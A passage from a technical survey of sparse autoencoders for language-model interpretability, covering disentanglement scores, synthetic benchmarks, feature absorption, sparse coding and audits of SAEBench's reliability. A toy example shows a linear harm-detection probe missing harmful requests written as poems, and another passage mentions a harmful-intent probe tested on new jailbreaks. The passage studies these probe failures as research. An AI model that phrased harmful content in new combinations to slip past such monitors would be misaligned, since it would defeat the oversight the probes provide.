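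The third test is whether latents have recognisable meanings. For each latent, Makelov and colleagues looked for the best match among the attributes and their combinations. Many latents had an F1 above 0.8, but the researchers describe this part as exploratory.

With the learned masks, partly random SAEs matched trained ones on SAEBench's version of RAVEL. The control test avoids this weakness, since control became significantly worse when Makelov and colleagues froze an SAE's decoder directions at their random starting values. The likely reason for the difference is that the masks could use any number of latents, while an edit in the control test uses at most two.

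However, the good results for TopK come from favourable conditions. These SAEs were trained on sentences in which little varied besides the three attributes, and they had exactly three active latents per activation. ReLU SAEs trained on web text did even worse at control than those trained on the task. The difference in training data may partly explain why the benchmark, which used general-purpose SAEs, gave a less favourable result. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that they imposed the attributes themselves and that identifying good ones takes considerable work for each task. Indirect object identification is unusual because other researchers had already done much of this work.

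## Tests where the true features are known, and what theory predicts

When an SAE latent scores badly on a real language model, it is hard to tell whether the SAE missed an attribute that the model represents or the model does not represent that attribute as a direction. Artificial data removes this doubt, because the researchers decide which features exist and when each is active. Research on image models relied on such data several years before anyone trained SAEs on language models, and it produced scores and a theorem that also apply to the search for single latents.

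### Scoring disentanglement in image models

The dSprites dataset contains images of simple shapes in six sizes, 40 rotations and 32 × 32 positions. Researchers trained variational autoencoders (networks that compress each image into a few latents) on such images without labels, then checked whether each factor, such as size or rotation, had its own latent.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap (MIG) for this purpose. For each factor v, it compares the two latents that carry the most information about v:

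gap for v = (I(best latent; v) − I(second-best latent; v)) / H(v)

MIG is the average gap over all factors. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-best latent's information because the best latent's information alone would not show whether several latents each hold part of a factor or whether one latent duplicates another.

Eastwood and Williams proposed the DCI scores (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) in the same year. They train a classifier or regression to predict each factor from all the latents and record how important each latent is for each factor. With K factors and L latents, the scores are

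disentanglement of a latent = 1 − H(p) / log K

completeness of a factor = 1 − H(q) / log L

Here p is the latent's importance for each factor and q is each latent's importance for the factor, both rescaled to sum to 1. A latent that matters for only one factor has a disentanglement of 1, and a factor that depends on only one latent has a completeness of 1. The overall disentanglement score gives more weight to important latents. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

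Suppose two factors, v₁ and v₂, are independent coin flips with values 0 and 1. The table shows scores for four sets of latents, each of which contains complete information about both factors.

| Latents | MIG | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ and v₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2v₁ + v₂ and a constant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| v₁, v₂ and a copy of v₁ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 |

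In the second row, the sum v₁ + v₂ reveals v₁ when it is 0 or 2, which happens half the time, so it carries half a bit about v₁. The difference also carries half a bit, so the gap is zero. MIG penalises this spread of v₁ across two latents, but a dense linear probe can still recover v₁ perfectly by adding the latents and halving the result.

MIG can be high even when one latent holds all the factors, a weakness that *FAVAE* (2019) describes and the third row shows. DCI detects this because it also checks whether each latent holds several factors. In the last row, the copy halves MIG but leaves disentanglement at 1, because each latent still holds only one factor. The completeness of 0.68 assumes that the classifier relies equally on both copies.

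### A theorem about learning without labels

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that learning disentangled latents without labels is impossible unless the researcher makes assumptions about both the method and the data. They showed that for two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many transformations mix all the factors with one another while leaving their joint distribution unchanged.

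If z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables, so are the mixtures (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Either pair could generate the same set of images, given a suitable rule for turning the variables into images. A method that uses only the images therefore cannot determine which pair is the true one, and if its latents match one pair, each latent mixes the two variables of the other.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to affect disentanglement more than the method, and the researchers found no way to pick the good models without labels.

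The theorem does not carry over directly to SAEs. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem ignores structure that real data may have, and SAEs assume a particular structure, sparsity. A feature that is exactly zero on most tokens has no probability density, so the theorem's condition fails. Suppose two features are each active on 10% of tokens, independently. Then 81% of activations lie at the origin, 18% lie on one of two lines, and only 1% lie elsewhere. The lines run along the two features' directions, and mixing the features would move them. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites classical results that sufficiently sparse and varied data determine the whole dictionary, but adds that training may still fail to find it.

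However, the theorem still requires an assumption about the data, since an SAE's sparsity penalty does not make a language model's activations sparse sums of features. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) tested whether they are by breaking activations down into sparse sums and estimating the number of active features from the size of the coefficients and the remaining error. Token embeddings from small BERT, TinyStories and GPT-type models were much sparser than random Gaussian vectors. So were the activations in every layer of four BERT models, with the first and last layers the sparsest.

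This supports the assumption, but on synthetic data the measure was accurate only up to about 20 active features and then levelled off. Deng and colleagues also warn that it may fail when features greatly outnumber dimensions, the situation SAEs are meant for, because sums of so many features start to look Gaussian. Even if activations are sparse sums of features, those features may not be the attributes that people have words for.

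### SynthSAEBench

To test SAEs on data that satisfy their assumptions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate activations directly, without a language model. Each activation has 768 dimensions and is a sum over 16,384 known features:

activation = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

The directions dᵢ are random and then adjusted to overlap less, b is a constant vector, and most of the strengths cᵢ are zero. The program generates an activation as follows:

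1. It draws the set of active features. Some are common and most are rare, and weak correlations make certain features occur together.
2. It enforces a hierarchy. There are 128 trees, in which each feature has four children down to three levels below the root, and they cover 10,880 of the features. A child can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and at most one child of the same parent can be active.
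3. It draws a strength for each active feature, typically between 4 and 5, and scales each child's strength with its parent's.

About 34 features are active at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the features' directions overlap about as much as those of a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

They trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each, on 200 million activations, at L0 values from 15 to 45. The dictionaries are deliberately too small for all the features, because the researchers expect the same to be true of SAEs for language models. Since the true features are known, three scores can compare them with the latents:

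- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature so as to make the total cosine similarity between their directions as large as possible, then averages the similarities.
- Uniqueness is the number of different features that are some latent's closest match, divided by the number of latents.
- The F1 score treats each latent as a detector of the feature closest to it in direction, counts any activation above zero as a "yes", and averages over the latents.

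The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, peaked at an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, with a precision of 0.980, a recall of 0.968 and an AUC of 0.9999. Linear probes do well here because an active feature adds 4 or 5 along its own direction, while the component along a random direction is typically about 1 (the average activation length, 28, divided by √768).

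### What the gap of 0.09 rules out

Current SAEs fall short of supervised probes on SynthSAEBench, even though every feature there is a direction by construction. Defenders of SAEs often respond to poor results on language models by arguing that the model may not represent attributes as directions, in which case no dictionary of directions could succeed. That argument cannot explain this gap. Wrong labels and attributes that consist of many features cannot explain it either, though both remained possible explanations for the results on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. All three may still account for part of the gap on real models, because the benchmark shows only that a gap can arise without them.

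The two F1 scores are not fully comparable, though. The researchers chose each probe's threshold to maximise F1 on labelled data, but fixed the threshold for latents at zero. Even a weak false activation therefore counts as a full false positive for a latent, and tuning its threshold might have closed part of the gap. The probes also cover the most common features, while a latent may match a rarer one.

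The comparison favours the SAEs in another respect, because their score averages over latents and so leaves out any feature that no latent matches. With 4,096 latents, at least 12,288 features are left out. Someone who needs to detect one of these features could still train a probe, but would find no latent for it.

The small dictionary probably also accounts for part of the gap. An SAE with too few latents to represent every feature separately can reconstruct activations better by mixing correlated features in one latent, which earlier work by Chanin and others calls feature hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as the problem to solve, not a flaw in the test. Their argument assumes that real models have more features than any SAE has latents, which is plausible, but nobody can check it directly. When they strengthened the correlations between features, most SAEs explained more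 of the variance in the activations, but the SAEs' F1 scores fell slightly.

A higher L0, meaning less sparsity, raised the latents' recall but lowered their precision. No L0 between 15 and 45 made both nearly perfect.

### Feature splitting and absorption

The hierarchy in SynthSAEBench creates the conditions for feature splitting and feature absorption, two of the failures discussed with the Matryoshka design. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied both in *A is for Absorption* (2025), using the first letters of words as attributes, which are easy to check.

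Absorption lowers the SAE's L1 penalty. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a direction s and the word "short" along a perpendicular direction t, both of length 1. The activation for "short" is s + t, since the word also starts with S. An SAE with one latent for each direction activates both latents, so its L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2.

The SAE can lower the penalty by giving the "short" latent the direction (s + t)/√2. With a value of √2, this latent reconstructs the activation alone, so L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the penalty from 2 to 1.41. The "starts with S" latent must then be zero on "short". Its encoder can use the direction s − t, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 for "short" and still gives 1 for other words that start with S. Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, so the training objective favours the one with the lower penalty, in which the "starts with S" latent misses "short".

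In a numerical example, 1,000 tokens start with S. One dictionary has a single latent that detects them all. In a second, this latent has split in two, one for the 750 lower-case tokens and one for the 250 capitalised ones. In a third, the latents for eight common words that occur 50 times each have absorbed the attribute. None of the latents has any false positives.

| Dictionary | Recall of best latent | F1 | AUC | Latents needed to find all 1,000 |
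|---|---|---|---|---|
| One complete latent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Split by case | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 2 |
| Eight words absorbed | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 9 |

A dense probe can still find all 1,000 tokens in every case, because the activations still contain s and only the SAE's description of them has changed.

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. A researcher who sees a latent for capital S will probably look for one for lower-case s, but can't tell from the "starts with S" latent which words it misses. If the researcher tests it only on rare words, its recall will be perfect. A k-sparse probe could add the eight word latents, but each is active on only 5% of the positive tokens, so the mean-difference rule gives them low scores and may not select them.

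Interventions also become less precise. Setting the "starts with S" latent to zero does not change the information about "short", but setting the "short" latent to zero removes both the word and its first letter. This is one way an SAE can entangle two attributes that the model represents separately.

The F1 scores on SynthSAEBench reflect absorption, mixed latents and ordinary interference between directions together, so they don't show how much absorption contributes. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to counter absorption, so their success is indirect evidence that absorption matters. They also had the highest MCC and F1 in a version of the benchmark with a hierarchy six levels deep.

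### Represented, but not linearly readable

SynthSAEBench trains and tests detectors on the same kind of data. In a paper at the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that both linear probes and SAEs fail when familiar concepts occur in new combinations.

Their argument starts from the distinction between writing a feature along a direction and recovering it with a dot product. When features outnumber dimensions, a probe for one feature always picks up some interference from others. A non-linear method can use the knowledge that few features are active to work out which ones they are. Garg and colleagues compared how many dimensions the two kinds of reading need for m features of which at most k are active. Up to constant factors, the numbers are

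non-linear reading: k log(m/k) dimensions are enough

linear reading: at least (k² / log k) × log(m/k) dimensions are necessary

For a million features with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that non-linear reading needs about 920 dimensions and linear reading about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096, which is enough only for non-linear reading. Both estimates assume that an unknown constant factor equals 1. In their simulations, the constant for non-linear reading was about 2, which would raise that estimate to about 1,840, still well below 4,096.

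However, the linear bound is for the worst possible combination of active features. With fewer dimensions than the bound requires, linear probes will fail on some combinations but can still work on typical ones. For SynthSAEBench, where 34 of 16,384 features are active, the formula gives a bound of about 2,000 dimensions. Linear probes reached an F1 of 0.974 on the benchmark even though it has only 768.

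### A harmful poem

The paper's smallest example has three features in two dimensions, of which at most two are active. Call them harm, chemistry and poetry, each with a strength between 0 and 1 when active, and suppose the model represents them along

harm: (2, 0)

chemistry: (−½, √3/2)

poetry: (−½, −√3/2)

The task is to flag requests whose harm exceeds 0.5. In training, harm occurs only with chemistry, though poetry also occurs with chemistry. The probe that separates these data perfectly computes the score y₁ + y₂/√3 for an activation (y₁, y₂) and flags scores above 1. In terms of the features, this score is

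2 × harm + 0 × chemistry − 1 × poetry

A chemistry request with a harm of 0.7 scores 1.4, and the probe flags it. A poem with the same harm and a poetry strength of 0.8 scores 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6, and the probe misses it. If all strengths are equally likely, the probe misses half of the harmful poems, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. The paper's general formula gives the same result for these angles.

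Adding harmful poems to the training data would not fully solve the problem. A perfect linear probe would have to ignore both chemistry and poetry, and no direction in two dimensions is perpendicular to both. Sparse coding does solve it, because the poem's activation is about (1, −0.69), and the only way to build that from positive amounts of at most two features is 0.7 of harm and 0.8 of poetry.

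An SAE is non-linear, so it could in principle find this answer. But its encoder learns a fixed mapping from the training data, and in a similar three-feature test it failed on the unseen pair. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder, the SAE reconstructed familiar combinations almost perfectly but still represented every activation from the unseen pair as one of the familiar combinations.

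### Sparse coding for each example

The alternative to a fixed encoder is to solve a new optimisation problem for every activation y, given a dictionary W:

minimise ½‖y − Wh‖² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + …)

The FISTA algorithm finds the coefficients by minimising an objective similar to the one used to train the SAE. It starts with all coefficients at zero, then repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error, shrinking them towards zero after each adjustment. This typically takes 100 to 300 steps, compared with a single pass through an SAE's encoder. FISTA doesn't use a learned mapping, so training affects its results only through the dictionary.

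Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran their test on synthetic data with 50 to 10,000 features, usually with ten active. When the first feature was active, the other active features came from the first half of the features in training and from the second half in the test. The task was to tell whether the first feature's strength exceeded 0.5, so guessing would be right about half the time.

With the true dictionary, FISTA was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size. With a dictionary learned by alternating between coefficients and directions, it reached about 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With more than 500 features, it was less accurate than the probe. Classifiers trained on SAE latents had no consistent advantage over those trained on raw activations at any size.

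The failures with large numbers of features may come from a lack of data. The experiments that varied the number of features used 5,000 training examples. With 10,000 features and ten active at a time, each feature appears in five examples on average, too few for any method to learn its direction reliably. The experiments that varied the amount of data used up to 100,000 examples, but only 100 features. The SAEs hardly improved with more data, and the JumpReLU version got worse. This is better evidence of a fault in the SAEs, although 100,000 examples is still far fewer than the 200 million in SynthSAEBench.

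### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

The published accounts of this work disagree. In the conference abstract, Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the fixed encoder and report that per-example coding substantially improves results on new combinations, even with an SAE's dictionary. In a later version, they report that replacing the encoder does not meaningfully improve results, because the SAE's directions are wrong. The page for their code, *Compositional Sparse OOD* (2026), gives the same explanation as the later version. Yet the later version describes its changes as minor corrections that leave the original claims intact.

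The results suggest that each explanation holds in some conditions. With 100 features, the directions of a TopK SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, but only about half of the latents its encoder activated were correct. FISTA could therefore work well with that dictionary. With 5,000 features, the text gives similarities of only 0.2 to 0.35 for both SAEs and classical dictionary learning, and no encoder can compensate for directions that poor. However, one figure caption contradicts this and gives the TopK SAE a similarity above 0.9 at every size, so the evidence on large dictionaries is unsettled.

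SynthSAEBench shows that a more powerful encoder can come with a worse dictionary. Of its five SAE designs, the matching pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. This design selects latents one at a time and subtracts each contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved further but its latents matched the true features less well, apparently because it had learned to exploit the overlap between directions. FISTA might avoid this problem because it adjusts all coefficients together, whereas matching pursuit fixes each contribution as it goes.

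### Which assumptions may fail in real models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also ran their method on two language models, using eight text-classification datasets from SAEBench.

| Average accuracy | Raw activations | SAE latents | Per-example coding, learned dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, per-example coding did better than the SAE on all eight datasets and better than raw activations on six. Its average lead over raw activations is fewer than two texts in a thousand, which is little reason to give up linear probes. The Pythia SAE is a weak baseline because the setup used only 50,000 training tokens. Above all, these tests contain no new combinations of concepts. The researchers say that no public benchmark withholds known combinations in natural text, so their main prediction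 remains untested on language models.

Whether the prediction holds in trained networks depends on several assumptions. The synthetic activations are exact sums of features, with no noise and no curved representations. Their feature directions are random, whereas training a real network can separate the directions of features if confusing them would increase the loss. The synthetic training data also exclude certain combinations completely. Most pairs of common concepts probably occur together at least occasionally in a large collection of ordinary text, which would help an SAE trained on it. A probe trained on a few thousand labelled examples is much more likely to encounter a combination missing from its training data.

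Another reason to doubt that important attributes are hard to read linearly is that later layers have to use them, and a neuron in the next layer can't run hundreds of steps of sparse coding. A neuron is a linear probe with an offset and an activation function, and Garg and colleagues show that these additions do not greatly increase the number of features a probe can read. If a later layer has to use an attribute in one step, training should favour arrangements in which a linear probe can read it too, at least for the combinations of attributes that affect the model's performance.

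The evidence from real models fits this expectation better than it fits a general failure of linear probes. Smith and colleagues' dense probe for harmful intent remained almost perfect on new jailbreaks. This result does not refute the theory, because nobody knows whether those jailbreaks combined Gemma's features in new ways. Researchers could test the theory directly by training a probe on texts in which two known attributes never occur together, then testing it on texts that contain both.

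## How reliable the benchmark scores are

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers who propose a new SAE design have to defend it with benchmark scores. Most of these scores come from *SAEBench*, which includes its own versions of sparse probing and RAVEL. Several papers from 2026 test the scores and find that some depend heavily on chance, while others barely differ between a trained SAE and a partly random one.

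### The eight tests in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues built SAEBench because researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. An SAE could do well on that measure without revealing anything about the model. With unlimited latents, it could store every activation as a separate latent and reconstruct each one perfectly with an L0 of 1.

| Test | What it measures |
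|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How well the model predicts text when the SAE's copy replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model can predict from a latent's description which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Accuracy of probes that use 1, 2 or 5 latents |
| Feature absorption | How often first-letter latents miss words that other latents cover |
| RAVEL | Whether swapping latents changes one attribute and leaves the others alone |
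| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but keeps other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted attribute from a probe's decisions |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting a few latents harms the probe for one class and spares the rest |

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests at ordinary sparsity, although they reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs. The researchers concluded that better reconstruction does not reliably make an SAE more useful. They also acknowledged that simpler methods beat SAEs on several tests, so the tests are mainly useful for comparing SAEs with one another.

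### Removing gender from a doctor classifier

SCR starts with a probe that the researcher has deliberately misled. Suppose the task is to tell doctors from nurses by their biographies.

1. The researcher trains a linear probe on male doctors and female nurses only. The probe can succeed by detecting profession, gender or a mixture of the two.
2. The researcher ranks the latents by how much their average activation differs between men and women, and sets the top N to zero.
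3. The misled probe classifies the altered activations of a balanced test set, in which half of each profession are women.

SCR = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data − accuracy before)

If deleting the latents raises the misled probe's accuracy from 65% to 80%, and a probe trained on balanced data reaches 95%, SCR is (80 − 65)/(95 − 65) = 0.5. If the deleted latents also carried information about profession, the misled probe's accuracy could fall below 65%, which would make the score negative.

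TPP uses several classes, such as four professions, with a yes-or-no probe for each. For the doctor probe, the researcher finds the N latents whose deletion harms it most, sets them to zero and tests all four probes again:

TPP = drop in the doctor probe's accuracy − average drop in the other three

The final score averages this difference over the professions. If the doctor probe falls from 95% to 75% and the others lose two points on average, TPP is 0.18. If "doctor" and "surgeon" shared their latents, both probes would lose accuracy and the score would be lower.

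Karvonen and colleagues report both scores for several values of N and focus on N = 20. These tests use linear probes only for measurement, so neither score measures how well latents detect attributes compared with probes.

### Noise between repeated runs

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, published in May 2026, David Chanin audited SAEBench, which he co-authored. He examined sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and a newer probing test that SAEBench has since adopted, which uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. He first ran each test five times on the same 
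Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 latents, and changed only the random seed, so any spread in the scores is noise from the test.

| Test | Mean | Standard deviation | Deviation / mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| SAEBench's own probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
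| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

For TPP at N = 50, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself. The noise was similar on three other SAEs, including one for GPT-2 small and one for Llama-3.1-8B.

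RAVEL's Disentangle score varies far less between runs than the two components it averages. Cause had a standard deviation of 0.019 and Iso one of 0.018, yet their average varied by only 0.001. When one component rises from one run to the next, the other must therefore fall by about as much, apparently because the learned mask balances the two differently each time.

The last column comes from a short calculation. Suppose two SAEs score 0.35 and 0.41 on SCR at N = 500, each in a single run. The test's standard deviation s is 0.022, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. For 95% confidence, the usual multiplier would be 1.96, but Chanin estimated s from only five runs, which raises it to 2.78:

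smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s = 3.93 × 0.022 = 0.086

The observed difference of 0.06 is smaller than this, so it could be noise. Repeating the test helps. With three runs per SAE, Chanin's formula gives a threshold of about 2.3s, or 0.05 here, and the same difference would count as reliable. With five runs it gives about 1.5s. (His text states 1.6s and 1.0s, which are too low for the formula.)

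These thresholds are only a rough guide for other SAEs, because s varied by a factor of up to about two among the four that Chanin tested. They also account only for randomness in the test, not for differences between SAEs of the same design trained from different random starting points. Comparing designs therefore requires more than one trained SAE of each.

### Scores that fall during training

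Chanin trained four SAEs, two Matryoshka and two BatchTopK, on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens and tested 28 saved versions of each. BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest latents across a whole batch of tokens instead of a fixed number on each token. Both probing scores, automated interpretability and RAVEL's Disentangle score rose as training went on. TPP rose at N = 10 but fell at N = 50 and above for all four SAEs. SCR also fell at N = 50 and above, and for the two BatchTopK SAEs it fell even at N = 10, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

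Chanin takes the decline as proof that the scores are flawed. That doesn't necessarily follow, because the training objective rewards feature absorption, so longer training could make latents worse at isolating gender while improving reconstruction. Activations with known features avoid this ambiguity because researchers can calculate each SAE's quality directly.

### Checking the scores against known features

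Chanin rebuilt the probing, SCR and TPP benchmarks on SynthSAEBench, whose synthetic activations are sums of known features, and applied them to 35 SAEs. A useful score should rank the SAEs roughly as MCC does, which measures how closely the latents' directions match the true feature directions. As a control, he ran probing and TPP on rarer features that the SAEs were too small to represent. Scores on those features should be unrelated to MCC.

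| Rank correlation with MCC | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing, combinations of features (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features the SAEs lack (N = 10, 100, 500) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR (N = 10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

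Probing is the only test that has a clear positive correlation with MCC at every setting, but its scores saturate easily. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP had no relation to MCC at N = 10, and at every N it correlated better with MCC on features the SAEs lacked than on features they could represent.

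SCR did reasonably well at N = 10, but it failed a more basic check by ranking a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin built this dictionary from the exact directions and activation values of 4,096 features. The fixed N is a likely reason for the failure. A perfect dictionary needs only one latent for an unwanted feature, so deleting ten also deletes latents for other features that tend to occur with it. An SAE that spreads the unwanted feature over ten latents avoids this problem. If this explanation is right, the problem should get worse as N grows, and at N = 500 better SAEs did score lower.

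SCR's correlation with MCC also depended on the data. On three variants of SynthSAEBench, it was 0.30 when features were rarer, −0.10 when they were more common and 0.90 when they varied more in strength. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so these correlations are rough, but they give no reason to trust SCR on a real model whose statistics are unknown.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

Most papers on SAE design compare similar SAEs, such as two versions that differ in one setting. To imitate this, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. He trained each variant from three random starting points and tested it at several stages of training. He then split the variation in each score into differences between variants, differences between starting points, and fluctuation during training.

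Differences between the variants explained more than 20% of the variation in only seven of the 34 scores, a level that chance alone would produce less than once in 1,000 times. Three of the seven measure reconstruction, and one measures the share of latents that are ever active. The other three are probing on the 113 datasets with k = 1 and with k = 5, and RAVEL's Disentangle score. For both SCR and TPP at N = 10, a different one of the four variants scored best from each of the three starting points.

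This result does not prove that the other 27 scores are bad. The variants differed in reconstruction, but they may isolate attributes equally well, in which case even an ideal test would not separate them. A researcher who ran the suite once would still have seen a winner on every score. The rankings from different scores also agreed more when the SAEs were less alike, with an average correlation of 0.44 across the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, compared with 0.08 across the four similar variants.

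Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. The evidence against them is the strongest in the audit because it comes from several independent tests. There is less evidence on the other scores. The training experiments used one language model and three starting points, the minimum for splitting the variation. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text, so he could not check them against known features. He did not audit the absorption and unlearning tests. Even a score that passes every check could be misleading on a real model.

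### SAEs with frozen random parts

The audit compares trained SAEs mostly with each other. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested how much of a trained SAE's score depends on what it has learned. They trained three kinds of SAE, each with one part held at or near its random starting values. The RAVEL score of 0.73, which matched the fully trained SAE's, came only from the kind whose decoder directions could still move a limited distance.

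| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, BatchTopK | Fully trained | Decoder can move a little | Decoder fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| SAEBench's own probing, k = 1 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| SAEBench's own probing, k = 5 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| RAVEL, Disentangle | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Automated interpretability scores were similar, averaging 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose decoder could change only slightly. Many latents of the partly random SAEs had sensible descriptions, such as words for kindness and positive traits.

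Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their random baselines match trained SAEs. They compared trained and partly random SAEs at two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. The trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and it did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with k = 1 and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed a real difference.

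Some of the close results on RAVEL are also weak evidence of what training adds. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the partly random ones scored 0.49 to 0.51. On Llama, the trained SAEs scored 0.53 and the partly random ones 0.48 to 0.52. An intervention that changes nothing would score about 0.5, so even the trained SAEs hardly separated the attributes at these layers.

The one baseline that did match on RAVEL is less random than it sounds, because its decoder directions could move during training as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any such direction being able to reach a given feature is practically zero. But a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to a feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A random direction in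 Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02. These latents can therefore align substantially with a feature, even if they can't match its direction exactly. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, the RAVEL score fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

Chanin ran a stricter control that used a random encoder and decoder and adjusted only a shared threshold to give the right sparsity. This SAE did clearly worse than the trained one on all six tests.

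| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Trained | Fully random | Decoder directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench's own probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.744 | 0.857 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.745 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.694 | 0.790 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, Disentangle | 0.697 | 0.291 | 0.290 |

These runs used reduced settings for some tests, so the scores are comparable only within the table. They show that SCR and TPP can be used to tell a broken dictionary from a working one, even though they rank working ones badly. On probing, a dictionary that has learned nothing still reaches 74%, and someone who didn't know this might mistake it for a mediocre SAE.

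The two sets of experiments are compatible. Training matters, but training half of an SAE recovers most of the score on several tests. The fully trained SAE's accuracy of 0.72 with a single latent is weak evidence that its latents match the model's features, because an SAE with fixed random directions reached 0.69.

### A dictionary made without training

An untrained dictionary can do well at sparse probing. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) built one from Gemma 3 4B's unembedding matrix, the weights that convert the final activation into a score for each possible next token. The matrix has one row per token, and they kept only the sign of each number in it.

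For each token, they found the tokens with the most similar sign patterns and divided these neighbours into groups. The neighbours of "France", for instance, split into names for its capital and names of other countries. Each group defines a concept, which consists of the dimensions where the group's tokens all have the same sign. An activation's score for a concept is the proportion of those dimensions where its sign matches the group's.

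They used sparse probes to compare 16,000 such concepts with a Gemma Scope SAE of about the same size on four datasets, which covered news topics, encyclopedia categories, languages and professions.

| Accuracy | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE | 0.891 | 0.940 | 0.949 | 0.944 |
| Sign dictionary | 0.837 | 0.921 | 0.945 | 0.946 |

The trained SAE had a clear advantage with one latent (k = 1), but the advantage disappeared by k = 50. Nalagatla and colleagues explain that their concepts detect kinds of token, so no single concept represents "sports article", but a probe can add up many concepts for sports words. Therefore, only the SAE's advantage at small k is evidence of something beyond vocabulary.

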